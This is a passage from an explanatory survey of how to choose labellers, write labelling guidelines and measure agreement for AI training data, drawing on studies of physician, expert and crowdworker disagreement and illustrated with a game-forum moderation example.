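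The study's small size limits what it can show about experts. Each text had only two expert labellers, so the expert figures come from 150 pairs of answers by ten people, and one or two unusual psychologists could produce a rise of 0.022. The significance test repeatedly resampled the texts but not the people, so it doesn't show how the results would vary with 25 different labellers. The study also had no comparison group that waited a month without labelling. It supports the claim that these labellers' answers changed a great deal while they worked, but it gives only weak evidence that practice made them better or that experts gained more from it than others.

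A project can still act on the first finding. If a third of the early labels would be different a month later, the project needs to recheck the first batch before combining it with the rest.

### Why physicians disagree

Expertise does not guarantee agreement. The largest recent analysis of disagreement among experts uses HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset for evaluating medical answers from AI systems. Physicians read a conversation and a model's reply, then marked whether the reply met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

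To find out where the differences came from, Borgohain and Mariathas wrote each judgement (1 for met, 0 for not met) as a sum:

$$y_{pc} = \mu + a_p + b_{r(c)} + e_{pc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is how lenient physician $p$ is in general, $b_{r(c)}$ is how easy it is to meet the criterion used in case $c$, and $e_{pc}$ is the remainder. They then estimated how much each part contributes to the total variance of 0.1807.

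| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Although the share is only 2.4%, physicians' pass rates typically sat six or seven percentage points above or below the average (the square root of 0.0043 is about 0.066). These differences matter if one physician marks all the replies from one model and a colleague marks all the replies from another. They matter much less for overall disagreement, which fell by only 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians.

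Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to physicians' differing reactions to individual cases and to chance variation in each person's judgement. But their equation has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether replies met a criterion. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is about 0.225 ÷ 2, or 0.11. Roughly a quarter of the remaining variance of 0.1477 then comes from differences between replies, on which physicians could fully agree.

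They also looked at 8,526 cases in which other physicians had classified the conversation by its type of uncertainty. Where the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. In odds, that is

$$\frac{0.280/0.720}{0.132/0.868} \approx 2.55.$$

Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled, an odds ratio of 1.01. So they could agree about replies to questions that medicine can't answer, perhaps because it is easy to see whether a reply admits the uncertainty. They disagreed more when they lacked facts such as the patient's age. This is useful because a project can add missing facts but can't resolve open medical questions. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the physicians may have applied different criteria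 to the different kinds of conversation.

This analysis can't establish whether medical expertise matters, because everyone in the data was a physician. Similarly, if the forum team had hired three people who all played the game, knowing the game could not have explained why they disagreed, even if it had greatly improved their labels.

Even among physicians, the 2.4% measures only how much they differ in average leniency. For example, a cardiologist and a dermatologist might both mark the same ten replies about hearts and ten about skin, with five good replies in each set. If each passes the five good replies in their own field and five at random in the other, both pass ten of the twenty. The physician share is then zero, although every disagreement between them arises because one lacks the other's training. The HealthBench analysis would count such disagreements in the leftover part.

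Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether a physician's specialty made a difference and found no effect, but they describe the test as underpowered. The dataset doesn't give specialties, so they had a language model assign one to each conversation and then guessed each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician had marked. Also, 94.1% of cases had only two physicians and no physician marked a case twice, so it's impossible to tell whether two physicians who disagreed would still disagree if they marked the case again.

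Agreement is lower still where the question is about values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Agreement beyond chance was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Low agreement is unsurprising, because the team designed the dilemmas so that both options were medically reasonable. But it shows that more medical knowledge won't settle such a case, so a project that needs a single answer has to choose a policy for it.

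Training can also fail to make labellers agree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to people with mental health problems on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had first attended a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences. On every scale, less than 30% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders. On the scale for whether a reply made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, and later explained that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

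Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement comes from professional philosophy and that better measurement can't remove it. That may be true of the disagreement about how direct a chatbot should be with a suicidal user. The dispute about reminders seems easier to resolve, because a guideline could specify whether a reminder is necessary. The psychiatrists might still dislike the rule, but they would be answering the same question.

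### Specialists and general labellers on preference labels

Studies of preference labels mostly ask whether specialists and other people choose differently. They do, though not always in ways that favour the specialists.

The most direct comparison of crowdworkers and experts uses MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of model replies. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because these are probably the easier pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts judging a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so an expert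 label often depends on which expert a project hires.

How much this matters depends on how developers use the labels. When Jha ranked the six models in the dataset, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels gave the same order because most of the individual differences cancelled out. With ten more closely matched models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the differences don't cancel out in the same way, although Jha did not train one to test this. Jha also found that three language models used as judges agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Developers who report that an automatic judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say whether those humans were experts or crowdworkers.

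Trained and general readers differ more sharply on writing quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 people from leading creative-writing programmes and 516 other readers compare short passages by human writers and by AI, without knowing which was which. When the models had received only instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the quality of the human passages by about eight to one, while the general readers leaned towards the AI. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more: their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers still had a clear preference as a group, so their low agreement doesn't mean they were guessing.

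After the team further trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups now preferred the AI passages, the trained readers with an estimated probability of 58% and the others with 70%. In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the gap between expert and lay judges of quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after the same kind of training. This is probably because the extra training removed the clichés by which experts had recognised the AI passages. Specialists added most when the replies differed in something they had learned to notice. A project that hired specialists a year ago to notice such differences should check whether its current models' replies still show them.

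Specialists also follow the guideline, which may not match what the developer needs. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA collected over 40,000 preference labels, using people with software engineering experience for the programming questions and people with relevant degrees for the scientific ones. A reward model trained only on the engineers' labels picked the right program in 54.8% of pairs on one test, compared with 59.5% for the same model trained on the general labellers' data and 66.7% when trained on the scientists' data. On a second test, the model trained on the engineers' labels scored between the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect the guideline is the cause, because it required the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas both tests measured only correctness.

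The team calculated very high agreement between the labellers in this dataset, almost 0.9 beyond chance, after keeping only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely. The figure describes the cleaned data, so it isn't evidence that the specialists agreed to begin with.

### Deciding what to pay for

Specialists can cost many times more than other labellers. Donhauser and colleagues paid crowdworkers £9 an hour, while *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts in mathematics and other subjects $250 an hour. At five minutes an item and three experts per item, each finished label costs $62.50.

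Such prices make sense when the right label depends on a fact that is in neither the item nor the guideline, and that an ordinary labeller can't reliably look up. Experts should judge whether a dose is dangerous, for example, while general labellers can judge readability. Sometimes giving labellers a tool works better than relying on either group unaided. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who had a language model to help them check facts labelled preference pairs better than people working alone, particularly where answers were objectively right or wrong.

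Training is the better choice when labellers understand the items but apply the guideline differently, as with the marked phrases in the restaurant reviews. It works best when the same people label a series of small batches and discuss each one afterwards. If a project recruits new crowdworkers for every batch, each group has to learn the guideline from the start.

Some projects need ordinary people as labellers. If a chatbot is for the general public, the preferences of 28 trained writers may be the wrong target, even if those writers agree with each other. Hwang and colleagues similarly advise against using the most specialised experts to check an automatic judge that stands in for general users.

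A pilot can settle most of this cheaply. The project gives about 100 items to two or three specialists and as many general labellers who have practised with the guideline, and asks both groups to explain the labels on which they differ. If the specialists agree with each other and can name a fact that the general labellers missed, they are worth paying for on that kind of item. If the specialists differ from each other as much as from the general labellers, hiring more of them won't help. During the main work, a few patterns can also suggest that the project chose the wrong labellers.

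| Sign | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| General labellers agree, but a specialist overturns their label by naming a fact | The labellers lack subject knowledge | Send items of that kind to specialists |
| Outsiders call a comment hostile and regular users call it a joke | The labellers don't know the material | Recruit regular users, or add a glossary |
| One labeller disagrees with everyone else throughout a batch | That labeller has misread the guideline | Ask for explanations, retrain the labeller and redo the batch |
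| One specialist gives nearly every item the same score | The specialist has a private standard for that criterion | Ask what would earn a different score |
| Specialists split mainly on items that lack background | The items lack information | Add the missing facts before hiring anyone else |
| Specialists split even with all the facts, and each can defend their answer | The question is one of values | Set a policy, or keep all the answers |
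| Specialists' labels train a model that fails its intended test | The guideline and the test reward different things | Compare the two before blaming the specialists |
| Labellers change many of their early labels when they see the items again | The main work began before they had enough practice | Relabel the first batch |

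## Writing instructions that labellers read the same way

Well-chosen labellers can still interpret the same instruction differently. Under version 1 of the forum's guideline, labellers had to mark a comment harmful if it insulted someone, but the guideline didn't specify whose idea of an insult to use. One labeller might go by their own reaction, another might guess what most players would think, and a third might try to work out what the company wants.

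Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should choose between two kinds of instructions before collecting any labels. With *descriptive* instructions, labellers give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. With *prescriptive* instructions, labellers apply one set standard whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate, but not a mixture, which neither surveys people's views nor applies a standard consistently. They reviewed 11 datasets of hateful and abusive language and could not clearly classify two of them as descriptive or prescriptive. One of the two had detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which labellers had to judge for themselves.

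### One comment, two kinds of instructions

Comment 640 in the forum example reads "You're being ridiculous". A and B let it pass, and C marked it harmful.

Under descriptive instructions, the question would be "Do you personally find this comment harmful?" All three answers are then right, as long as they are sincere, and the team should keep them all, since a majority vote would discard some of the personal views it asked for. The team can't tell from the labels alone whether someone pressed the wrong key, because there is no standard to check them against. Low agreement shows that people's views differ, but the team can learn little from it about how carefully they worked. Three people are also too few for a survey. If a third of the forum's users would find the comment harmful, three users picked at random would all call it harmless about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$.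 Röttger and colleagues mention that Sap and colleagues collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

Under prescriptive instructions, the team needs a rule that decides the case. Suppose version 3 of the guideline adds that attacking what someone is as a person is an insult, but criticising their behaviour is not. "You're being ridiculous" is about behaviour, so the right label is "not harmful". C's label is now an error because the labellers are being asked a different question. Any disagreement now points to either a labeller's mistake or an unclear rule, and the team has to find out which. C might reply that "you're being an idiot" is also phrased as a comment on behaviour, in which case version 3 needs another sentence. Even if C follows the rule from then on, C may still find the remark insulting, but the file won't show that.

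To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using a detailed guideline. The third answered the same question as the second group, but with only a one-sentence definition. The table gives raw agreement, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label, and kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

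| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The people given the short definition agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own views, and the posts that divided one group did not differ systematically from those that divided the other. The people with the definition had probably fallen back on their own views. Telling labellers to be objective therefore achieves little unless the guideline also tells them how to decide. Version 1 of the forum's guideline was no longer than that short definition.

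The gap is partly due to the choice of posts. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one, where a guideline has more disagreement to resolve than on ordinary posts. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that the detailed guideline set a sensible boundary between the labels.

### Asking about features or about the rule

Guideline writers often split one hard question into several easy ones. The forum team could ask labellers whether a comment contains an insult, a threat or an obscenity, and have a program mark it harmful if any answer is yes. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking directly whether an item breaks the rule.

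The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for comments on a discussion forum. Each code listed three features, and an item with any one of them broke the code. A dog, for example, broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or looked aggressive. For each code, crowdworkers labelled 2,000 images or comments. Some answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the code, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether the item broke it. Others saw the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Twenty people labelled each item by each method.

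The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically match. The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points higher for clothes and comments. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals, rising to 63.3% among the meals whose features labellers had disagreed about most.

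Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told a further group what the judgement was for (such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school) without showing them the code. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone, which is plausible, though the study did not test it. Wrongly calling a dog unsuitable could leave its owner without a home, for example, while the wrong label "large" only misdescribes the dog.

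Some of the gap may come from mistakes adding up across questions. A labeller who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If the chance is 5% each time, an acceptable dog will seem to break the code in $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of cases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged whether the code was broken also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The researchers recruited the groups in successive batches and did not assign people at random, but the difference persisted when they accounted for age and gender, which they knew for some of the participants.

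The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. With the forum comments, switching to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels but using a larger language model raised it by 2.1%, though these results varied a good deal between training runs. The test favours models trained on direct judgements because it uses the same kind of label, which is fair if the model will enforce the rule. A model that only has to find pictures of large dogs should learn from the feature labels.

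Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature questions "descriptive", but they use the word differently from Röttger and colleagues. They count even "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" as a question of fact, because the labeller isn't deciding whether someone has broken a rule. So if the forum's classifier will hide comments, the guideline should show labellers the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Labellers can still mark the features as reasons for their decision. The same problem arises whenever a machine applies a written rule to feature labels.

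### Why people prefer different replies

The instructions for preference labels are often looser still, since "Which reply is better?" leaves labellers to decide what counts as better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how often labellers reach opposite conclusions, using the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Jha used MultiPref to compare crowdworkers with experts. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of replies, and three to five people rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper treats a one-point difference between the scores of the two replies in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

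They counted a pair as divided if its labellers preferred different replies, but left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Labellers were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 31% overall. They had strong preferences for opposite replies on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why labellers disagreed, the researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset on which labellers were divided and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 more such pairs from each dataset, and their agreement gave kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The columns below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have more than one cause.

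| Cause | What labellers differ about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
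| Capabilities | Whether to refuse a task as impossible for the model | 4% | 4% |
| Answer or refusal | Whether to do what the user asked at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistake in a reply, which some labellers miss or consider minor | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Errors in the replies, such as invented facts, played a part in only 14% of the pairs that labellers disagreed on in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from labellers' individual preferences, not their mistakes.

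The table supports this less firmly than it seems. It has no category for careless labels, and the researchers assigned the causes themselves, after the fact. Most pairs of replies differ in length, so the researchers could easily have put disagreement caused by a bored labeller clicking at random under "length". A labeller who overlooked an invented fact might well withdraw the label on learning of it, which would make it a label error. To find out how many of the labels the labellers would defend, someone would have to go back and ask them, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with their labellers' explanations.

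A guideline could address several of the ten causes of disagreement, for example by stating a preferred response length or saying whether a model should answer a vague request or ask what the user means. Asking labellers to judge helpfulness and safety separately also helps a little. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 61.7% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.0% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety.

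### Scores that can show a split

If the guideline leaves such questions open, the division among labellers largely disappears from the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the combined HelpSteer2 scores and tested it on pairs left out of its training data. The model's scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points where labellers agreed on the better reply and 1.22 points where they were divided. Among the divided pairs, the gap was 1.34 points where labellers strongly preferred opposite replies. A language model used as a judge також picked a winner about as often in the divided MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in the agreed ones (73.1%).

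The usual reward model gives each reply a single number, so it has no good way to represent a split among labellers. If half of them love reply A and half love reply B, the best it can do is give both replies the same score, as it would if nobody cared which reply they got.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each reply, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that reflects how much people differ. A labeller's preference then depends on the difference between two scores drawn from these distributions:

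$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right).$$

The $\rho$ term accounts for people's tendency to give similar replies similar scores. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

Suppose two replies have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that about 79% of labellers will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only about 20% ties, with 23% of labellers strongly preferring each reply. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predictions match the labels people gave as closely as possible.

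On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred reply as often as a standard one (66.4% of the time, against 66.3%) and was better at recognising sharply divided pairs. It scored 0.615 at this, compared with 0.458 for the standard model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.615 means that, given one sharply divided pair and one agreed pair, the model picks out the divided one about 62% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts how many labellers will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. This modest accuracy is enough to help choose pairs for extra labels or to leave some out of training, but the model doesn't replace asking several people, and training it requires several labels per pair.

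### What the labellers are there to do

A distribution of scores shows that people disagree about a reply, but not whose view should prevail. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on which of three roles the labellers have.

Under *extension*, labellers stand in for the system's designers, who can't label everything themselves. The designers should choose labellers who judge as they do, test them against the designers' own labels, and overrule them when the labellers get something wrong.

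Under *evidence*, labellers know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's views, such as what it finds offensive. Designers who simply overrule these labellers are ignoring information. For facts, the project needs people with relevant knowledge and can expect them to agree. For a community's views, it usually needs a representative sample and has no reason to expect agreement.

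Under *authority*, labellers have a right to decide, somewhat like a small legislature, and the designers follow their decision even if they think it is wrong. Coyne argues that labellers can have this right only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions; ordinary crowdwork meets neither condition.

Prescriptive instructions suit extension, and descriptive ones suit authority or evidence about a community's views. Neither kind fully suits evidence about facts, because a doctor who judges a dose gives a personal opinion on a question that still has a right answer.

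*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested candidate labellers on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank a model's replies. Coyne reports a soft threshold of 75% agreement, and notes that the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This is a clear example of extension, as the researchers stated openly that "we are aligning to our preferences".

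Anthropic gave crowdworkers more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with its models, and did not filter them by agreement. When it checked afterwards, its researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. That agreement was poor if the crowdworkers were supposed to judge as the researchers would, but if they were supposed to provide evidence of what other people find helpful, the disagreement was part of the information Anthropic wanted.

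Neither company kept strictly to one role. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for, knowledge its researchers may have lacked. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers on Slack, which reintroduced its own views. Coyne considers these inconsistencies minor. He worries more about developers who publicly credit experts or the community with a decision but can still discard any label they dislike, because they seem to have shared responsibility that they actually kept.

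Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality a developer wants. The designers could settle a chatbot's tone, experts could judge its medical facts, a sample of the community could say what is offensive, and a representative body could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. The developer would still have to decide what to do when these conflict, for example when an accurate reply is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges this, and points out that training on a single overall preference also weighs such qualities against each other, but with weights nobody chose.

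### Instructions for each item

One guideline can't anticipate everything people ask a chatbot. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on a family of reward models, therefore added instructions for each preference pair. A language model classified the request, judged how objective and how controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a good reply should have, and wrote a short guideline for that pair alone. People who checked 500 of these guidelines rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average.

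To test whether this helped, the team had the same labellers work on three comparable sets of pairs, each under different conditions. The team then used each set to improve the same reward model, which initially averaged 71.0 on a group of standard tests.

| What labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the information and guideline for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
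| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the comparison, the team trained a model on each set as it stood, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points could therefore be chance, and the 0.7 points that the guidelines added are only slightly more than that 0.6-point difference. The full protocol clearly helped, but it combined stricter rules with better tools, so the experiment can't show how much the rules contributed.

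The tests also favour a single standard. The team noticed that in several of them the preferred reply tends to be clearly better. Its own labellers prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on. The comparison therefore doesn't show that strict instructions are best where people reasonably differ, and the team concedes that its protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

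### Testing and revising the guideline

Even a carefully written guideline contains sentences that seem clear only to their author. Teams usually find these by running a pilot, in which several people independently label the same small set of items. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for labelling Chinese court decisions, treats the pilot as a test of the rules rather than a source of usable data. This is sensible, since labellers who know their answers will count may hide their doubts.

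The team then compares the answers and looks for the reason behind each disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest asking whether the task was badly designed, whether the guideline was ambiguous, and whether a clearer explanation would resolve the disagreement or the answer depends on personal judgement. The item may also lack a necessary fact, as in the medical conversations in HealthBench, in which case rewording the guideline will not help.

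*LazyReview* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely labellers agreed after each revision of their guidelines. The labellers read criticisms from reviews of scientific papers and decided which kind of lazy reasoning, if any, each one showed. One kind was dismissing results as "not surprising". Two doctoral students first labelled 50 criticisms using a conference's existing guidelines, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.31. The team added missing categories and fuller descriptions, and kappa rose to 0.38 on the same 50. It then gave the students a worked example of each category and 50 new criticisms, and kappa rose to 0.52.

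By then the two students knew the task well, so the team gave the three versions to new labellers who had not helped write them. Their kappas were 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. This suggests that the improvement came largely from the instructions rather than from an understanding that only the two students shared. However, the new labellers also gained practice as they worked, and with 50 items the rise from 0.32 to 0.36 could be chance. The largest gain came with the examples, which many guidelines leave out.

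Some projects don't test revised instructions on new labellers. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) has the same experts label again after a revision, and finds that two rounds are usually enough. But people who have just discussed a rule may agree about it even if nobody wrote down the conclusion, whereas new labellers have only the written instructions to go by.

Teams often keep revising their guidelines after the pilot. The team that relabelled ImageNet, a large image collection, had to change its guidelines repeatedly partway through, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial summaries, the team refined its guideline over batches of 10, 30 and 92 summaries to produce version 1. It then labelled another 368 summaries before making the three changes that produced version 2.

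*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging the date, version and agreement after every revision of the instructions. The advice is meant for language model prompts, but the same log works for instructions to people. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) has labellers record which part of the guideline they applied to each item. If a rule later changes, the team can find every label that depended on it.

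Without such a record, the team can still work out which labels a change could affect. Version 2 of the forum's guideline only added an exception for friendly teasing, so it can only change labels from "harmful" to "not harmful". Of the 1,250 labels made under version 1, the team therefore needs to recheck only the "harmful" ones, which would be 250 labels if they make up about a fifth of the total. The team lead's message that doubtful comments count as harmful could instead change any "not harmful" label the labeller had doubts about. Nobody recorded those doubts, so the team would have to recheck every "not harmful" label or withdraw the instruction.

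### When everyone makes the same mistake

Comparing labels can only reveal a misreading if some labellers don't share it. Suppose all three forum labellers take "threatens someone" to include threats against characters in the game. They will agree perfectly that "I'm going to kill your healer" is harmful.

Kraus and Kroll retell a case, first described by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein in 1999, in which strict definitions produced consistent but misleading labels. Researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and achieved the high agreement they had worked for, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labellers had apparently applied the definitions faithfully, but few viewers would have grouped the two programmes together.

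The best protection against misread instructions is to mix in control items that the guideline's author has already labelled. Scattered mistakes on these suggest carelessness. If several labellers make the same mistake, they have probably misread the same sentence, or the author has left something out. The author should also read some items on which everyone agreed, because a team that reviews only disagreements will miss items that everyone mislabelled in the same way, such as "I'm going to kill your healer".

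Differences in how labellers read the instructions can also show up in the labelling records. If the share of "harmful" labels jumps on the day of a briefing but the comments haven't changed, the briefing probably changed how people read the rule. If a category is almost empty, labellers may not have understood it. If newcomers agree with each other but not with the experienced team, the team may be following a convention that isn't in the guideline. In all these cases, it helps to ask a few labellers to explain the rule in their own words without looking at it.

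### One standard or every view

Kraus and Kroll generalise from the television study, arguing that when a judgement depends on people's own backgrounds and beliefs, as with sexist language, researchers should rely on labellers' ordinary understanding of the words and keep the disagreements. Röttger and colleagues think that whether to do this should depend on what the labels are for, even for a subject as contested as hate speech.

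For a classifier that will enforce rules, Röttger and colleagues have the better argument. The forum must either hide comment 640 or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat similar comments alike. A written standard makes this possible. It also gives users something definite to object to, whereas a majority vote by three anonymous labellers comes without reasons. But whoever writes the standard may overlook people who experience the comments differently, and high agreement between labellers will then make the omission harder to notice.

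When labelling is meant to show what people want, a single standard can hide their differences. If 44% of the disagreements in a dataset involve the length of replies, a rule favouring short replies will raise agreement, but users who prefer long ones won't like the short ones any better. A chatbot could instead ask users what they prefer or adapt to each of them, but its developers can only plan for this if the labels show that people differ. There is little to gain, however, from preserving the view that an invented fact is true.

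To estimate, within about nine percentage points, what share of users find a comment harmful, the forum would need around 100 labellers per comment. All 1,000 comments would then take 100,000 labels instead of 3,000. The team could instead survey 100 users about 50 borderline comments, which takes 5,000 labels, and use the answers to decide where version 3 should draw the line. The regular labellers would then apply version 3 to everything else. If the survey included enough people from the groups that receive most of the abuse, the team could also see whether the proposed line would leave up comments that those groups find harmful.

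Whichever instructions the team chooses, it should keep each labeller's answers, not only the majority label, so that it can combine them differently later. It still can't change the question those answers respond to. If A, B and C have said only whether they personally find a comment harmful, the team can't work out from their answers whether they think it breaks the forum's rules.

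## Measuring agreement and estimating each labeller's accuracy

A team that keeps every labeller's answers can calculate how often the labellers agree. Under certain assumptions, it can also estimate each labeller's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The agreement figures are easy to misread, and the accuracy estimates can be badly wrong if several labellers make the same mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

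Suppose labellers A and B label 100 comments from a heated thread on the game forum and 100 from a quiet one. Their *raw agreement*, the share of labels that match, is the same in both threads, but their kappa differs.

| Thread | Both say harmful | Only A does | Only B does | Both say not harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
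| Quiet | 2 | 10 | 10 | 78 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

They agree on 80 comments in each thread, but they would agree on some even if they labelled at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller marked the same number of comments "harmful" but chose them at random. In the heated thread, each labeller marks 30 comments harmful. By chance, both would say harmful on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of comments and not harmful on 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, so $P_e$ is 0.58 and kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or 0.52. In the quiet thread, each marks 12 comments harmful, so $P_e$ rises to 0.789 and kappa is 0.011 ÷ 0.211, or 0.05.

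The gap comes from the comments labelled harmful. In the heated thread, A and B both labelled 20 comments harmful, where chance would give about 9. In the quiet thread, they both labelled 2 harmful, where chance would give 1.4. They agreed on 78 harmless comments in the quiet thread mostly because both labelled nearly everything harmless.

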